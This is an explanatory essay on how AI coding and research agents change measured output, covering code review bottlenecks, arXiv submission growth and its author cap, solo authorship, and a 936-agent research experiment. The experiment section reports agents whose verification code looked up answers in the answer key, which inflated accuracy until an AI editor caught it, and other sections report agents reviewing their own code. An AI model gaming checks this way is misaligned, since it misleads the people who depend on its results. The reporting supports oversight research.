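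In Chen and Stratton's model, AI changes both how much code people submit and how good it is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a team submits 100 pull requests a month and reviewers send back 20, each of which needs a second review, for a total of 120 reviews. If agents raise submissions to 123 and reviewers send back 40% instead of 20%, the team needs about 172 reviews. If reviewers still have time for only 120, the team finishes about 86 pull requests a month, down from 100 without agents.

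Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article on the study, blames the quality of the drafts rather than their volume. Requests for changes nearly doubled while the size of a pull request stayed the same, so adding reviewers might not address the cause. But the number of pull requests also rose. In the example, the extra volume alone would add 28 reviews and the lower quality alone would add 20, so both could contribute. Some firms may also have tightened their approval rules after outages, which would increase requests for changes even if the code were no worse. For a researcher, poor drafts are a reason to have the agent test its work more thoroughly before a person looks at it, while too many drafts are a reason to start fewer projects.

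Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November, with 655 firms and data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that in the revised version lines of code rise by 44% and resolved issues by 13.7%, though the 13.7% is only borderline statistically significant. Finished work therefore probably increased, by about a third as much as code. The new estimate is above the 12% that the August version ruled out, perhaps because the newer data include better tools, though the sample of firms also changed.

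The revised paper also estimates that firms moved people from writing code to reviewing it. Coding labor fell by 22.7% and review labor rose by 43.4%, while the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, compared with an expected 17.2% if firms had picked reviewers at random. Review capacity therefore depends on how many people understand each part of the program, and that number is hard to increase quickly. A researcher who starts a direction far from their colleagues' work has even fewer people who can check it. In Chen and Stratton's simulations, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding.

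### From lines of code to releases and users

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses public GitHub data and internal Microsoft records to follow more than 100,000 developers. It separates three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; interactive agents, which a person supervises in real time; and autonomous agents, which take a task and return a pull request. It matches each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the adopter's own year were probably using it privately.

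| Stage | Output with all three generations of tools, relative to output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Quartz (2026) reports a 20% increase in releases, while MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports 30%. In the May 27 version of the paper, 20% is the increase from interactive agents alone, and 30% is the increase from all three generations of tools together. Autocomplete accounts for about 10%, so autonomous agents added almost nothing to releases, even though they raised the cumulative gain in commits from 140% to 180%. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to finish more projects by running agents in the background, but these agents were also the newest tools, and developers had the least practice with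 them.

Developers worked in 50% more repositories, which are folders that each hold one software project. This is the figure closest to the number of research directions a person pursues. Some of the added repositories were presumably new ideas, but the figure measures breadth only loosely because it also counts repositories where a developer just fixed one line in a colleague's program.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the additional software. Releases of new apps have accelerated sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store since mid-2025, and more mildly on Google Play. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four marketplaces studied, and a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The apps may be worse, or people may take longer to discover them, and the data cannot distinguish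 these explanations. Publishing more papers could similarly fail to increase the total amount read, because researchers have limited time.

The developers chose when to adopt, and some may have taken up a tool because they were about to start a large project. This is less worrying because adopters and their matches had followed similar trends beforehand, and because Demirer and colleagues ran the same test on coding tools without AI. But the researchers could judge quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and the data leave out most software that companies build for internal use.

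### Why a large gain in code becomes a small gain in output

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If extra code could easily replace human review, a team with few reviewers could make up for them by writing more. If each piece of code needs its own review, more code is of little use without more reviewing. They model what happens at one stage when the input from the stage before it grows by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same:

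G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*G* is the factor by which output grows, θ is the weight of the input from the earlier stage, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The estimated σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight (θ = 0.5) and AI quadruples the input from the earlier stage. Then 4⁻³ is 1/64, the average of 1/64 and 1 is about 0.508, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.25, so output rises by 25%. Doubling the input would raise output by 21%. With unlimited input from AI, the first term disappears and output rises by only 26%.

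Each further stage reduces the gain again, so if the 25% increase goes through a second stage of the same kind, about 10% remains. A tool that helps a little with the last stage can therefore be more useful than one that helps enormously with the first.

These gains are much smaller than the doubling in Greenblatt's formula, which has an elasticity of one, or the tripling in the time budget, where the researcher spends the saved hours on judgement. The 26% limit assumes that nobody moves hours between stages, a simplification that Demirer and colleagues acknowledge. If AI quadruples the input and people put 25% more effort into the later stage, output rises by 56%. An agent's benefit to a researcher therefore depends heavily on whether the hours saved on coding go into checking and writing. Chen and Stratton's estimates suggest that firms have begun making this shift.

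Kwa (2026), a note for METR, is more optimistic about how much of a gain in code reaches research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this increase, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output under every economic model considered, though others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that new lines of code are as good and as concise as old ones. In the GitHub data, lines of code grew about six times as much as commits, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. If much of Anthropic's additional code is also padding, the gain in research would be smaller than Kwa calculates.

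### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a company where output at a later stage did rise a lot. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year, with no limit on AI tool spending. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones, a sign that something had gone wrong, fell slightly.

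The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't game the public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to personal use of AI. The rest of the doubling occurred among all developers at the same time, so it could have come from better models and automated review or from something unrelated to AI.

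The gain also varied by developer and by project. Developers in the top quarter of AI use roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5–26%, and light users gained nothing, although this may be because more productive developers use more AI. Adoption raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. If research is similar, agents will help more with a new line of work than with a long-running project full of old code, which would favor starting new directions.

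This company got past the review bottleneck largely by having people review less. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%, while automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The small number of reversals is reassuring, but reversals would not reveal a subtle fault or code that is becoming hard to maintain. The study of this company also had no data from an issue tracker. Pull requests increased in Chen and Stratton's firms too, so the two studies may differ less on finished work than they appear to from the headline numbers.

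*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey that found similar pressure at other firms. Of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders surveyed, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organizations relied on coding agents to review code that those agents had written. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in the result about review capacity.

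*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined over 2,100 public code repositories from AI developers and other organizations with AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, though this gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. People who operate whole fleets of agents run the most work in parallel and have the least of it reviewed. Their rate was already lower before agents arrived, at about 50% in early 2024, and has since fallen to under 30%.

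### Timing people who run several agents

None of these studies measures how long a developer spends on each task. METR tried to measure this in the trial whose volunteers increasingly refused to work without AI. Its February 2026 report, which covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers from its earlier study and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero effect. METR considers the refusals the main problem, but it also found the recorded times unreliable for developers who used several agents at once. These developers often did an unrelated task while an agent worked, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

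In the fan-out example, a supervisor runs eight agents, each needing 15 minutes of attention in every two hours, and finishes eight jobs in two hours. If each job would also have taken two hours by hand, timing the jobs from start to finish shows no time saved, even though the supervisor gets eight times as much done. Counting only the 15 minutes of attention per job gives the right answer, but few people can keep accurate records while switching among eight jobs. Survey answers about hours saved have the same weakness when researchers run experiments in parallel.

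METR also estimated time savings from 5,305 transcripts of its staff using Claude Code. An AI model judged how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and a researcher compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times across seven people, which METR's researcher treats as a soft upper limit on the true gain. This method counts hours as saved even on tasks that nobody would have done without AI.

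Randomizing people instead of tasks would let researchers count what each person finishes in a month, however many agents that person runs. METR lists this as an option but expects it to detect effects less reliably and to make recruiting even harder, since it would require developers to give up AI entirely.

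## arXiv's record submissions and its limit of two papers a month

Trials that count what each person finishes in a month are hard to run, but arXiv's public submission counts roughly track output for whole fields. arXiv is a server where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields post papers before peer review. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and on October 1 it began limiting each person to two submissions a month. Submissions could rise because people pursue more questions, because they split the same work into more papers, or because more people are posting. These explanations have different implications for the number of research directions per person.

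### A break in early 2026

In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, the physicist Contaldi (2026) looked for the date when growth changed, using only submission counts and the author lists, dates and categories attached to each paper. Contaldi did not try to detect AI-written text, because detectors are unreliable and drift as models change. arXiv has grown roughly exponentially for three decades, so the logarithm of its monthly count follows a straight line. Contaldi modelled it as

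ln N = trend + month of the year + number of weekdays + changes of slope

using data from 2010 onward. The month term absorbs yearly patterns such as university terms, and two fixed changes of slope absorb the pandemic. A computer search then tried every month as the date of a further change. An extra change always improves the fit, so Contaldi accepted one only if the improvement outweighed a penalty for the added complexity.

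The search found two changes. The first, in mid-2022, came before ChatGPT and reflects the expansion of AI research within computer science. The second falls between December 2025 and February 2026, a few months after companies released models that could work on their own for long stretches. Leaving out September's record count does not alter the timing of the second change. Adding a third change anywhere between January 2023 and November 2025 made the model worse.

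Contaldi then compared fields by extending each one's trend from January 2022–November 2025 over the next ten months, to September 2026. Submissions with no computer-science listing had been growing by 8.1% a year, close to arXiv's historical rate, but over those ten months they were 17% above trend. Mathematics was 27% above its trend, with twice as many submissions in September 2026 as a year earlier. Statistics was 26% above, condensed matter physics 12% and astrophysics 9%, while quantitative biology was 12% below.

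Some of the timing does not fit an explanation based on agents. Growth in statistics, economics and astrophysics submissions sped up gradually between late 2024 and mid-2025, before the new models came out. The differences between fields are better evidence for it, because the largest increases came in fields where a researcher can do all the work at a desk. Theoretical and experimental particle physicists share conferences and funding, yet annual growth in theory papers rose from 4% to 22% while growth in experimental papers fell from 14% to 11%.

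The order does not match how many researchers use coding agents, since the one survey Contaldi found put mathematicians last. But execution in mathematics mostly means derivations and proofs, not code. AI's ability to do a field's main work may matter more than how many of its researchers have adopted a particular tool.

### Why machine learning shows no excess

Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category, cs.AI, were 5% below trend, and those to its language-processing category, cs.CL, were 21% below. Submissions to its machine-learning category, cs.LG, were about 5% above trend.

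Between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, cs.AI papers increased by 42.7% and mathematics papers by 43.6%. Only the mathematics increase counts as a large excess over the earlier trend, because mathematics had been growing by 7% a year and cs.AI by 47%. The lack of an excess in cs.AI does not rule out that agents have increased machine-learning output.

Agents may have kept cs.AI growing when it would otherwise have slowed, since a field can't grow by 47% a year forever. Machine-learning researchers may also have adopted AI tools gradually from 2023, in which case the effect is already part of the trend. Or a lack of compute may have limited their output, which would not happen to a mathematician. We can't tell these explanations apart from the counts alone.

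In fall 2025, arXiv began requiring review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review before submission. According to 404 Media, arXiv said that generative AI had made papers without new research results especially easy to write. The rule did not affect ordinary research papers, according to The Decoder. It probably removed some papers from the computer-science counts just before the ten months that Contaldi examined, which further complicates the comparison.

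arXiv's own figure for cs.AI looks very different. It reported that submissions to the category had grown more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi (2026), whose post *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To* criticizes the new limit. The growth rates that Contaldi measured, 40.5% and then 42.7%, compound to only a doubling.

The two figures probably differ because they count different things. Each arXiv paper has one primary category and can also be cross-listed in others, and Contaldi counted every paper listed in cs.AI either way. Suppose cs.AI listed 3,000 papers in a month of 2024, 500 of them as their primary category, and 6,000 in a month of 2026, 3,000 of them as primary. Listings would have doubled while primary papers grew sixfold, partly because authors who once chose cs.LG as their primary category now choose cs.AI. arXiv's figure may also include submissions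 that its moderators rejected, which don't appear in the public record. The doubling is probably the better guide to how much AI research has grown.

### More mathematicians, or the same ones publishing more

To find out who wrote the additional mathematics papers, Contaldi downloaded the full records for September 2025 and September 2026, leaving out papers with a computer-science listing. The number of papers equals the number of distinct authors times papers per author divided by authors per paper. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, which gives each factor's exact contribution to the growth.

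| Mathematics | September 2025 | September 2026 | Share of logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 3,945 | 8,203 | 100% |
| Distinct authors | 8,267 | 13,536 | 67% |
| Papers per author | 1.11 | 1.27 | 18% |
| Authors per paper | 2.33 | 2.09 | 15% |

Contaldi concludes that the growth came mainly from a broad population of authors rather than a few prolific ones. The number of people with more than five papers in the month rose from 3 to 53, and the share of papers with at least one author who had three or more that month rose from 7.8% to 23.5%. But more than three quarters of the papers had no such author. Growth was spread across subfields, ranging from 1.6 times in numerical analysis to 2.9 times in differential geometry.

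The 14% rise in papers per author can understate how much more individual mathematicians are producing, because "distinct authors" counts only people who posted that month. Someone who posts two papers a year will appear in roughly one September out of six. If that person starts posting four a year, they will appear in roughly one September out of three, still usually with a single paper. Most of the increase in personal output would therefore be counted as more authors.

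A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. If 43,000 mathematicians each posted at random times, averaging about two and a half papers a year, about 8,270 of them would appear in a typical month, with 1.11 papers each, as in September 2025. If the same people posted 1.87 times as often, matching the growth in total author credits, about 14,200 would appear, with 1.21 papers each. The actual figures for September 2026 were 13,536 and 1.27.

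The data fit fairly well with no new mathematicians and nearly twice the output per person, but they would also fit an influx of newcomers who each posted one paper. Comparing names over two full years instead of two months would help show which happened, though someone would still have to read the papers to learn whether a mathematician who posted twice as many was working on more questions.

### The rise in solo-authored papers

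A researcher who joins four team papers may contribute a small part of each, but a solo author is responsible for a whole project. The number of solo-authored papers is therefore a better measure of how many projects one person can handle. Contaldi tracked this number in four fields, again leaving out papers with a computer-science listing. The growth columns compare January–September 2026 with the same months of 2025.

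| Field | Solo share, January 2022–November 2025 | Solo share, September 2026 | Growth in solo papers | Growth in multi-author papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28.8% | 37.7% | 70% | 33% |
| Condensed matter physics | 7.6% | 11.8% | 71% | 13% |
| Quantitative biology | 11.7% | 16.9% | 44% | −9% |
| Experimental particle physics | 23.6% | 19.9% | 28% | 6% |

In quantitative biology, solo papers increased even though the field's total output fell. The records do not give career stage, so they cannot show whether the missing coauthors were students.

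Experimental particle physics is the control, since its measurements come from large collaborations that an agent cannot replace. Its solo share did not rise over the ten months. Its 28% growth in solo papers followed an 11% fall, and over two years solo papers grew by 13% and multi-author papers by 30%. The control is imperfect because the field posts only about 200 papers a month, which makes the figures noisy, and because some of its solo papers were probably written by one physicist on behalf of a collaboration.

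Alsudais (2026), in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, found the same reversal across arXiv. The share of papers with one author fell from 20.6% in 2015 to 10.9% in 2024, then rose to 11.2% in 2025 and 17.0% in the third quarter of 2026. Authors do not seem to be posting alone and adding colleagues afterward, since only 511 of the 435,268 papers that had one author in April 2022 had gained a coauthor four years later.

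The share rose in all eight of arXiv's main subject areas. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, it rose by 2.6 percentage points in computer science and 2.2 points in mathematics. So the way computer scientists work has changed in some way, even though the number of papers has stayed fairly close to its trend. Alsudais did not test whether AI was the cause.

*Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026) dates the turn three years earlier. Using OpenAlex, a database of scientific publications, Matsui found that the long decline in solo authorship halted or partly reversed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But Matsui chose that month in advance as a dividing line and compared the slopes before and after it. The slope can change without the share of solo-authored papers rising, if a steep fall levels off.

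That may be much of what happened. In OpenAlex figures that Alsudais compiled with different filters, the solo share fell from 30.0% in 2020 to 22.5% in 2022. It was then 22.4% in 2023, 20.9% in 2024 and 23.0% in 2025. The trend line for the last four years is nearly flat, and the only clear increase came in 2025. However, Matsui tested other dividing years and found that the later trend rose in many fields (11 of 26) only when the dividing year was 2022. Chatbots may have slowed the decline in journals by helping people write, and the sharp rise on arXiv may have come only once agents could do more of the research.

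Matsui also looked at how much solo authors' papers differ from one another. A language model converted each paper's content into a list of numbers, and Matsui measured the distances between papers by the same person. After 2022, the papers of people who published alone covered a 23% narrower range than those of people who published with coauthors. The solo papers were also no further from their authors' earlier joint work. People seem to have been doing alone part of what they used to do in teams, rather than branching out. However, the data end in 2025, before most researchers had agents.

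### Do authors who use AI write more papers?

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how a person's output changes after they start using AI, which counts for whole fields cannot show. They used 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv and two other servers between 2018 and mid-2024, and trained a detector on abstracts that a language model had rewritten. They treated an author's first flagged abstract as the date when that author adopted AI. After that date, adopters on arXiv posted 36% more papers compared with similar authors who had no flagged abstracts. The gain ranged from 24% to 89% across servers and groups of authors, and was generally largest for people likely to be writing in a second language.

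Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, object that this way of dating adoption creates an apparent gain by itself. Suppose an author posts an average of one paper a month, at random times, and a detector flags 30% of papers at random. The month before the first flagged paper cannot contain a flagged paper, and months with few papers are the most likely to contain none, so that month averages 0.7 papers. Later months have no such restriction and average one. Output appears to rise by 43% even though the author's actual rate hasn't changed.

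In general, if a useless detector flags a share *p* of papers, then

apparent gain = 1 / (1 − p) − 1

Renault and colleagues confirmed the problem in simulations, then repeated the original analysis on real papers and found a gain of about 43%. The gain was about 45% when they instead flagged papers for containing the word "data", "paper" or "find". It averaged 35% with random flags, and was 12% when they applied the AI detector to papers from before ChatGPT.

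The original team replied in August 2026 in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They accept that the problem is real but say it is too small to explain their result. They argue that a fair test needs to flag papers at random at the same rate as the detector, which flagged 14.7% of them. At that rate, the detector still showed a gain about 13% larger than random flags did.

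Kusumegi and colleagues also tried methods that avoid the problem. In one, they used 2023 papers to identify authors who had adopted AI, then compared those authors' output in early 2024 with early 2022. Output rose by 17%, or by 25% with a stricter definition of AI use. This comparison has no control group, so the increase includes the effect of anything else that raised output over those two years. In another, they compared new adopters with authors who had not yet adopted AI or never did, and found a gain of about 7%. They consider this a lower bound because some of the comparison group adopted AI soon afterwards.

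The original 36% was probably too high, and a figure between 7% and 25% is easier to defend. AI may not have caused even that increase. Someone with three papers nearly ready has more reason to try a writing tool than someone with none, and Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation. A gain of this size would also be hard to see in arXiv's totals. If a third of authors each wrote 10% more, a field's output would rise by about 3%, which is less than half of a normal year's growth.

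The study has limited relevance to delegated experiments. It excluded the core AI categories, and its data end before coding agents were common, so it mostly measures help with writing. Contaldi avoids the dating problem by using calendar dates for everyone, but therefore has no estimate for individual users.

### The limit and its critics

Boboris (2026) announced arXiv's new limit in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Boboris explains that before AI, there was a practical limit on how fast people could produce independent papers, and volunteer moderators restrained the few who went far beyond it. Nobody now knows where that practical limit is. September's submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets, about two for every nine papers. arXiv calls the rule a "stopgap" while it improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

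arXiv limits each person to two new submissions per calendar month across all subjects. Rejected submissions count toward the limit, but papers that a coauthor submits do not. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) points out that a separate limit of three active submissions at a time has existed since 2024.

The rule applies to whoever submits the paper, so the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. Alsudais notes that a solo author can't do this. In the time budget, a researcher with an agent finished about six projects a month, but without co-authors that person could now post only two a month on arXiv. Researchers could respond by combining several small results into one paper. If many do, paper counts after October 2026 will understate the number of projects.

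Avasthi argues that arXiv is tying the pace of science to how much time its moderators have. The limit applies to everyone, although Thomas Dietterich, the chair of arXiv's advisory council, says a small share of authors causes much of the moderation work. Organizations that mass-produce papers can rotate submitters, while a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work has to wait. Rejected papers count toward the limit, so people may hold back unusual work. Avasthi also objects to arXiv's request for polished papers, because a preprint server is useful partly for sharing small or negative results early.

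The mathematics data give some support to the objection that the rule is badly targeted. The limit can only have displaced papers with an author who appears on at least three in a month, and Contaldi found that these made up at most 23.5% of September's total. This is consistent with what Dietterich said about moderators' time, because a few people could take up much of that time with submissions that never appear in public, and mathematics may differ from cs.AI.

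Avasthi would rather have authors attach their data, code and a record of what AI did, and let software check them. That would be a better filter than a quota if it worked, but building it may take a while. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that possible tools exist, but the difficulty is in testing and deploying them, and they soon go out of date as AI changes and users adapt.

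Submissions kept growing despite the limit. arXiv received 42,152 in October, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, which had the same number of weekdays, and 52% more than in October 2025. The total might have been higher without the rule. Contaldi had predicted only a modest effect, arguing that most of the growth came from people who each submit one or two papers.

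arXiv also punishes authors who do not check what AI has written. Under a policy it clarified in spring 2026, they risk a one-year ban. Each author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents by signing it, as Dietterich explained in a statement that TechSpot reported. arXiv requires unmistakable evidence, such as references to papers that do not exist or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the year is up, some authors may have to get their work through peer review before arXiv will take it, typically for three papers, CERN Courier reports.

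A specialist quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) doubted that arXiv could enforce such a ban at scale. The ban also covers only the most careless cases, and a wrong coefficient that looks plausible is not evidence of that kind of carelessness.

### A paper drafted in an afternoon

Contaldi used Claude Opus 5.5 to produce the analysis of arXiv and recorded how long it took. Contaldi asked the model the first question at 14:36 on October 22, 2026, and about 3.75 hours later had a complete draft, with the data, statistics, figures and text. In that time the model used its tools 176 times and retrieved about 12,000 paper records. Contaldi estimates that the same work would otherwise have taken at least a working week, or about ten times as long.

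This is one person's estimate, for a project unusually well suited to an agent because it used public data and standard statistics and had almost no computing cost. The 3.75 hours cover only the work up to the draft. The paper is dated October 27, five days later, and Contaldi does not say how much of that time went into checking and revision.

The draft also took a lot of Contaldi's attention, with about 60 interactions with the model, or one every four minutes on average. If each interaction took two minutes, the fan-out formula would give one agent working at a time, so Contaldi could hardly have supervised an unrelated project that afternoon. The gain came from finishing one project sooner, which would still allow more projects over a year.

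Two Purdue University researchers intervened far less. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, they describe giving groups of agents a topic, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimization and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimated that reviewing everything would take them months.

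## An experiment with 936 AI agents, and whether more studies cover more ground

A collection of paper-length drafts like the one at Purdue can cover many research questions or repeat a few. A much larger experiment, Agent AlphaXiv, gives some idea of which to expect. Over twelve weeks, 936 AI agents read papers, ran experiments and posted 936 studies to their own preprint server. בליזובסקי (2026), in *האם סוכני בינה מלאכותית יכולים לעשות מדע?*, dates the experiment from mid-August to November 2026 and describes subjects ranging from machine learning to solar physics and checks of medical studies. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, which runs a platform for discussing papers, led the experiment, and Markus Buehler of MIT was among the senior authors.

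*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment that began with one laboratory, grew to five and ended with 35, each with human operators. The operators supplied hardware, set budgets and chose research topics. The rules left the coding, debugging and editing to the agents, about two thirds of which ran on Claude models. In most experiments, the agents trained or examined language models with publicly downloadable weights and at most 14 billion parameters. Models of that size are cheap to work with, and other agents could check a result by running the code.

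### Checking worked when agents ran the code

The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. When auditing agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested. The audit rules out invented numbers in those claims, but a badly designed experiment would also pass it.

A check also has to cover a paper's code. At a journal that one laboratory founded, the AI referees read only the text of papers, and they stopped working when their credit ran out. The AI editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead, and within 15 minutes it had found a serious fault in each. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. Another agent saw the editor's warning, audited its own submission and found leaked answers there too. Without the leak, the submission's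 accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

The referees that read only text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions mentioned the problem. A guest editor also turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the deposited data. These tests overturned a paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones.

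Many of the agents ran on the same family of models and had the same blind spots. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, summarizes a similar experience from a protein design competition. Adding a separate reviewing agent helped there but did not guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions.

The agents were also poor at interpreting their results. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded server as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A researcher with two dozen projects could therefore leave much of the code checking to agents, but would still have to read the conclusions.

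### Few new ideas

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human work but introduced far fewer new concepts. Both findings need some qualification.

In the general comparison, two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 human preprints from the same months on a 10-point scale, without seeing who wrote them. The agent studies scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigor and 0.39 points lower for novelty. The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. The ratings may not be very reliable, because the Gemini models read only text, and all 21 text-only AI judges that the researchers checked failed a simple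 test with scrambled words.

The novelty gap was much wider in continual learning, the agents' most popular subject, which concerns how a model can learn new tasks without losing old skills. Ahmad, Schmidgall and their colleagues compared 125 agent studies with 166 papers on the subject from major conferences. They found that 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agent studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. Most agent studies only diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built.

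This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Conference reviewers reject many papers that lack novelty, whereas the agent studies had not been screened this way. The agents also earned as much credit for negative results as for positive ones, so they had less reason than human authors to keep looking for a method that outperformed others. But where agents and humans had asked the same question, only the humans turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use, and selection by reviewers seems unlikely to explain all of that difference.

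### About 27 studies per laboratory

The 936 studies come to an average of 26.7 for each of the 35 laboratories. Torres counts 43 authors on the paper, which makes about 22 studies per author. The median project in the survey of research on large AI models took four people 123 days, longer than the whole experiment. The agent studies were probably much smaller, but the experiment finished far more projects per person.

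The number of research directions is harder to work out. Continual learning alone accounted for 125 studies, nearly as many as five average laboratories produced in total. These studies may cover 125 different questions, or only a few questions tested on many small models.

One way to allow for repetition is to calculate an effective number of directions:

D = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + ...)

where each *p* is the share of studies that belong to one direction. If a laboratory spreads 27 studies evenly over 27 questions, D is 27. If it puts 18 of them into one question and asks nine others once each, it has worked on ten questions, but D is only about 2.2. Both laboratories would report the same number of studies.

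Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) make a similar distinction in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, a study of arXiv submissions that treats the number of papers and their value as knowledge as separate quantities that can change at different rates. To calculate D for a real laboratory, someone has to decide which studies belong to the same direction. Researchers who compare thousands of papers usually use a language model to measure how similar they are, as Matsui did.

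### Ideas that stay close to their sources

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, used this approach on 219,655 research ideas that AI systems had generated in 12 scientific fields. They grouped papers into 155 research areas by the references the papers shared. They then gave an AI system the titles and abstracts of five related papers and asked it to propose a new idea. They tested five systems, four of which could search for more literature, each with five language models. They instructed the systems to produce novel ideas, in one case an idea "unlike anything seen before".

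In a typical example, five papers covered how neural networks can relate distant points in a graph. One used random walks through the graph, and another used a kind of attention based on polynomials. All five systems proposed a variation or combination of those two techniques, and three gave their proposal a name beginning with "Poly".

To measure similarity, a language model first extracted the research question and method from each idea and each human paper. A second model turned this text into a long list of numbers, which works like an arrow pointing in some direction. Texts about similar things get arrows that point in similar directions. The distance between two texts is

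distance = 1 − cos(angle between their arrows)

so identical texts have a distance of 0 and texts whose arrows are at right angles have a distance of 1.

Tang and Yang averaged this distance over all pairs within a research area and got 0.554 for AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers, or angles of about 63.5 and 66.4 degrees. The difference is statistically clear but small, and it appeared in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics. The AI ideas also stayed closer to their five starting papers, at an average distance of 0.322 from the center of the five, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five.

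That second comparison is a little unfair to the AI systems, because they had to build on the five papers they received, whereas a human author may cite a paper in passing while working on something else. The distance also depends a lot on the system's design. A model that answered once averaged 0.265, while Agent Laboratory, in which two AI agents discuss the plan, averaged 0.382, nearly as far as human papers. But Agent Laboratory's ideas were more alike than those of any other system, so it seems to have moved away from its sources in much the same direction each time.

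Four of the five models were small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. GPT-5.4, the strongest, produced the narrowest range (0.518, compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers), although Tang and Yang used it for only about 1% of the runs. However, in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) found that models that reason before answering explored a wider range of hypotheses than models that do not, whose ideas clustered tightly. Newer models may therefore do better, but this is uncertain.

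### Evidence from 41.3 million papers

A narrow range of ideas matters only if researchers pursue them. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to identify from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. It classified 310,957 as using AI, or 0.75% of the total.

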